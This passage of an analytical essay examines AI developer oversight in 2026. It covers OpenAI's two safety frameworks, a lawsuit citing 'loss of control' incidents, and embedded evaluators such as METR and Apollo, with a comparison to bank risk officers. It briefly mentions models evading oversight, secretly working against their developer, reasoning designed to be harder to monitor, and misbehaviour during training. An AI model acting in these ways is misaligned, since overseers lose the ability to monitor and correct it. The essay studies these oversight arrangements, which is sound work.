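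The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and help decide what the auditor tests. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

A state attorney general can ask a court to order a company to hand over evidence, which an invited auditor cannot do. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had already negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring, sued the company. According to ITPro, he described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI may defeat these allegations, but if the case goes forward, it could reveal whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee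 about the earlier incidents.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 is the best available test of whether developers promise less when their promises can be enforced. The critics at Not For Private Gain consider it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The table compares the two documents.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
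|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves threat models, judges danger levels and safeguards, and advises on release | Its recommendations inform the written case for accepting a risk |
| Models at the highest danger level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards | OpenAI does not release a model while the risk is unacceptable, but promises no halt to development |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, for the risk that a model evades oversight |
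| Outside tests | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit" outside input |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and a wider range of ways to lose control |
| Legal penalty for a breach | None specific to the document | Fines under California's law |

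The critics are right about the halt to development and about internal models, and largely right about the advisory group. In the newer framework, OpenAI calls the decision on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold a "holistic judgment" but doesn't say who makes it. The written case for accepting a risk draws on recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". If that phrase applies to the group as well as the experts, OpenAI could comply with the framework without hearing from the group.

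The advisory group is also only one of seven parties that may propose changes to the newer framework. The company's lawyers oversee the process and decide which changes are needed. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", whereas in 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve its safety framework.

The two documents differ less on outside testing than the critics suggest, because OpenAI had already given itself discretion over when to invite testers. The newer framework also covers more kinds of risk and is stricter in a few places. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. It must also consider every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. An advisory group member who disagrees with a release could ask to see the written reasons, which might be easier to challenge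 than an executive's general confidence.

OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation and says the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The two laws define risks differently from OpenAI's own policy, so a single document might have been confusing. The newer framework is also a public summary of the version OpenAI prepared for the EU, and the full version may assign responsibilities more clearly. Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

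That explanation is reasonable, but it also means the critics are right on their main point, which is that the promises going beyond the law are in the document the law is least likely to enforce. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain notes that some people claimed the release broke California's law and cast doubt on whether OpenAI was following the Preparedness Framework. Three months later OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI wrote the document as it did, since the company would have needed something for the EU in any case.

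OpenAI didn't delete the stronger promises in May, a milder result than the theory predicts. The revision of its Preparedness Framework that it announced in August should be a better test. If OpenAI removes the halt at the highest danger level without adding an equally demanding rule, the critics' suspicion will look much better supported.

### Evaluators with desks inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with nearly the same access to a developer's staff and systems as an employee. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised such access in September 2026, and the companies then spent weeks negotiating what the evaluators could see and publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade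 secrets. The dispute suggests that the arrangement was more than symbolic.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access to its internal systems. It wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and system access roughly on a par with that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design).

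Excluding architecture is understandable, since a rival could copy a good design, but it may also hide something important. One dispute at OpenAI before it dismissed three safety researchers was about designs that make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. An evaluator who can't see the design can still test how the model behaves, but may find it harder to tell whether a future version will be more difficult to monitor.

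Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with only METR in the highest. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

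OpenAI had already tried something similar. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Their work was separate from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Straits Times, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They were escorted on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the building.

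OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and, unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what it had removed. Mint reports that METR has said OpenAI redacted some of the findings, but readers can't judge how much those findings mattered. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, which they had not verified. If the fixes are real, the pilot improved OpenAI's safeguards without full public disclosure.

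On 16 November, OpenAI announced the agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary considerably, as the next table shows.

| Evaluator and developer | What it may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Internal systems, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
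| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | The monitoring system, with code, documents and some staff | Three weeks, a public summary only, redactions they could not disclose |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, conversations mainly with pre-approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
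| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders "find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that there are no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

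Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of a research team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the limits it lists come largely from the assessors' own announcements. In September, OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is ordinary practice for security flaws, which attackers could otherwise use, but for other findings it mainly gives the company time to prepare its reply.

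The more serious gap for OpenAI's internal bodies is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such a check would clearly help the Safety and Security Committee, which is part-time and has no known staff. Transluce may come a little closer to one in a second assessment planned for early 2027, when it expects to learn how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model. METR can already report on Anthropic's practices.

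### Who can send the evaluators home

No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep these particular evaluators. Each company controls the accounts, laptops and offices, so in practice it could cut off access at any time, whatever notice its contract requires. The evaluators can also leave. Some arrangements expire automatically. The pilot with METR and Redwood finished in August, and Apollo's and Transluce's current assessments run for an agreed number of months or weeks.

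The accord makes it harder for a company to go without an outside evaluator, but it wouldn't stop a company from replacing a critical evaluator with a friendlier one. Anthropic has a partial safeguard, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust can reject the outside reviewers the company selects for its risk reports. It isn't clear whether the Trust can also reject embedded evaluators.

The main deterrent to ending an arrangement is publicity, so it matters whether the public would find out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered an earlier pilot with several companies. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave the process silently at any time, that it had set a high bar for contesting redactions, and that it had avoided some unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions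 and asked for clearer disclosure standards in future.

METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't seem short of money. But an evaluator still needs a developer's invitation to test an unreleased model. That gives it a reason to be polite even when it doesn't depend on the developer's fees, and a safety lead who hopes for an outspoken ally may be disappointed.

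### Evidence from banks

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners, while six people at a leading AI developer would struggle to keep up with the documents. Krell sells related services, but his point about numbers is fair. The difference in legal power is probably even larger, since a bank can't ask its regulator's inspectors to leave.

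Banks also provide some of the best data on whether strong internal risk staff make a difference. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli used public filings to build an index of how strong and independent risk management was at 72 listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The sample included most of the country's largest.

Part of the index measured the standing of the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of limiting the bank's risks. It covered whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best-paid executives, and the ratio of their pay to the chief executive's. The rest covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its independent directors had banking experience.

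Ellul and Yerramilli then compared banks' scores on the index with their later risk and performance. One of their main measures was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis of 2007–2009 had lower tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans, better operating results and better stock returns. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

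The result is some evidence against Frimpong's hypothesis that extra governance structures weaken control, and against the stricter sceptics, who would expect a risk officer's rank to make little difference. But it doesn't show that promoting a risk officer makes a bank safer. A board may appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages because it is already cautious, and its bank might have done just as well with a junior risk officer.

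Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between banks. This method can't rule out a change that affects both the risk officer's strength and the bank's risk-taking, such as hiring a more careful chief executive. A bank that plans to take more risk may also hire a stronger risk officer to manage it, which would make risk officers look less effective than they are.

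The index also combines formal position with pay and experience. Someone who believes in written powers could attribute the effect to the risk officer's rank and the active committee. A follower of Bourdieu would point out that pay relative to the chief executive's is a fairly good sign of standing. The combined score can't separate these explanations, so we can't tell from it whether a law that created the post without the pay or prestige would have the same effect.

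AI developers, like banks, can earn money now by taking risks that may cause rare, enormous losses later, and outsiders would bear much of the damage. In both industries, the people who understand a risk often work for the people who profit from it. The EU's requirement for a monitoring executive who doesn't run research or products follows a division of labour that banks already use.

AI developers also differ greatly from banks. Banks have decades of records on loans that went bad, but no developer has comparable data on disasters caused by AI. A developer's risk officer therefore has to argue from tests and scenarios, which executives can more easily dispute. There are also too few leading developers for a study like Ellul and Yerramilli's. Finally, bad loans eventually lower a bank's share price, but a developer's shares could keep rising as its models became more dangerous, until an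 accident that mostly hurt people who weren't shareholders.
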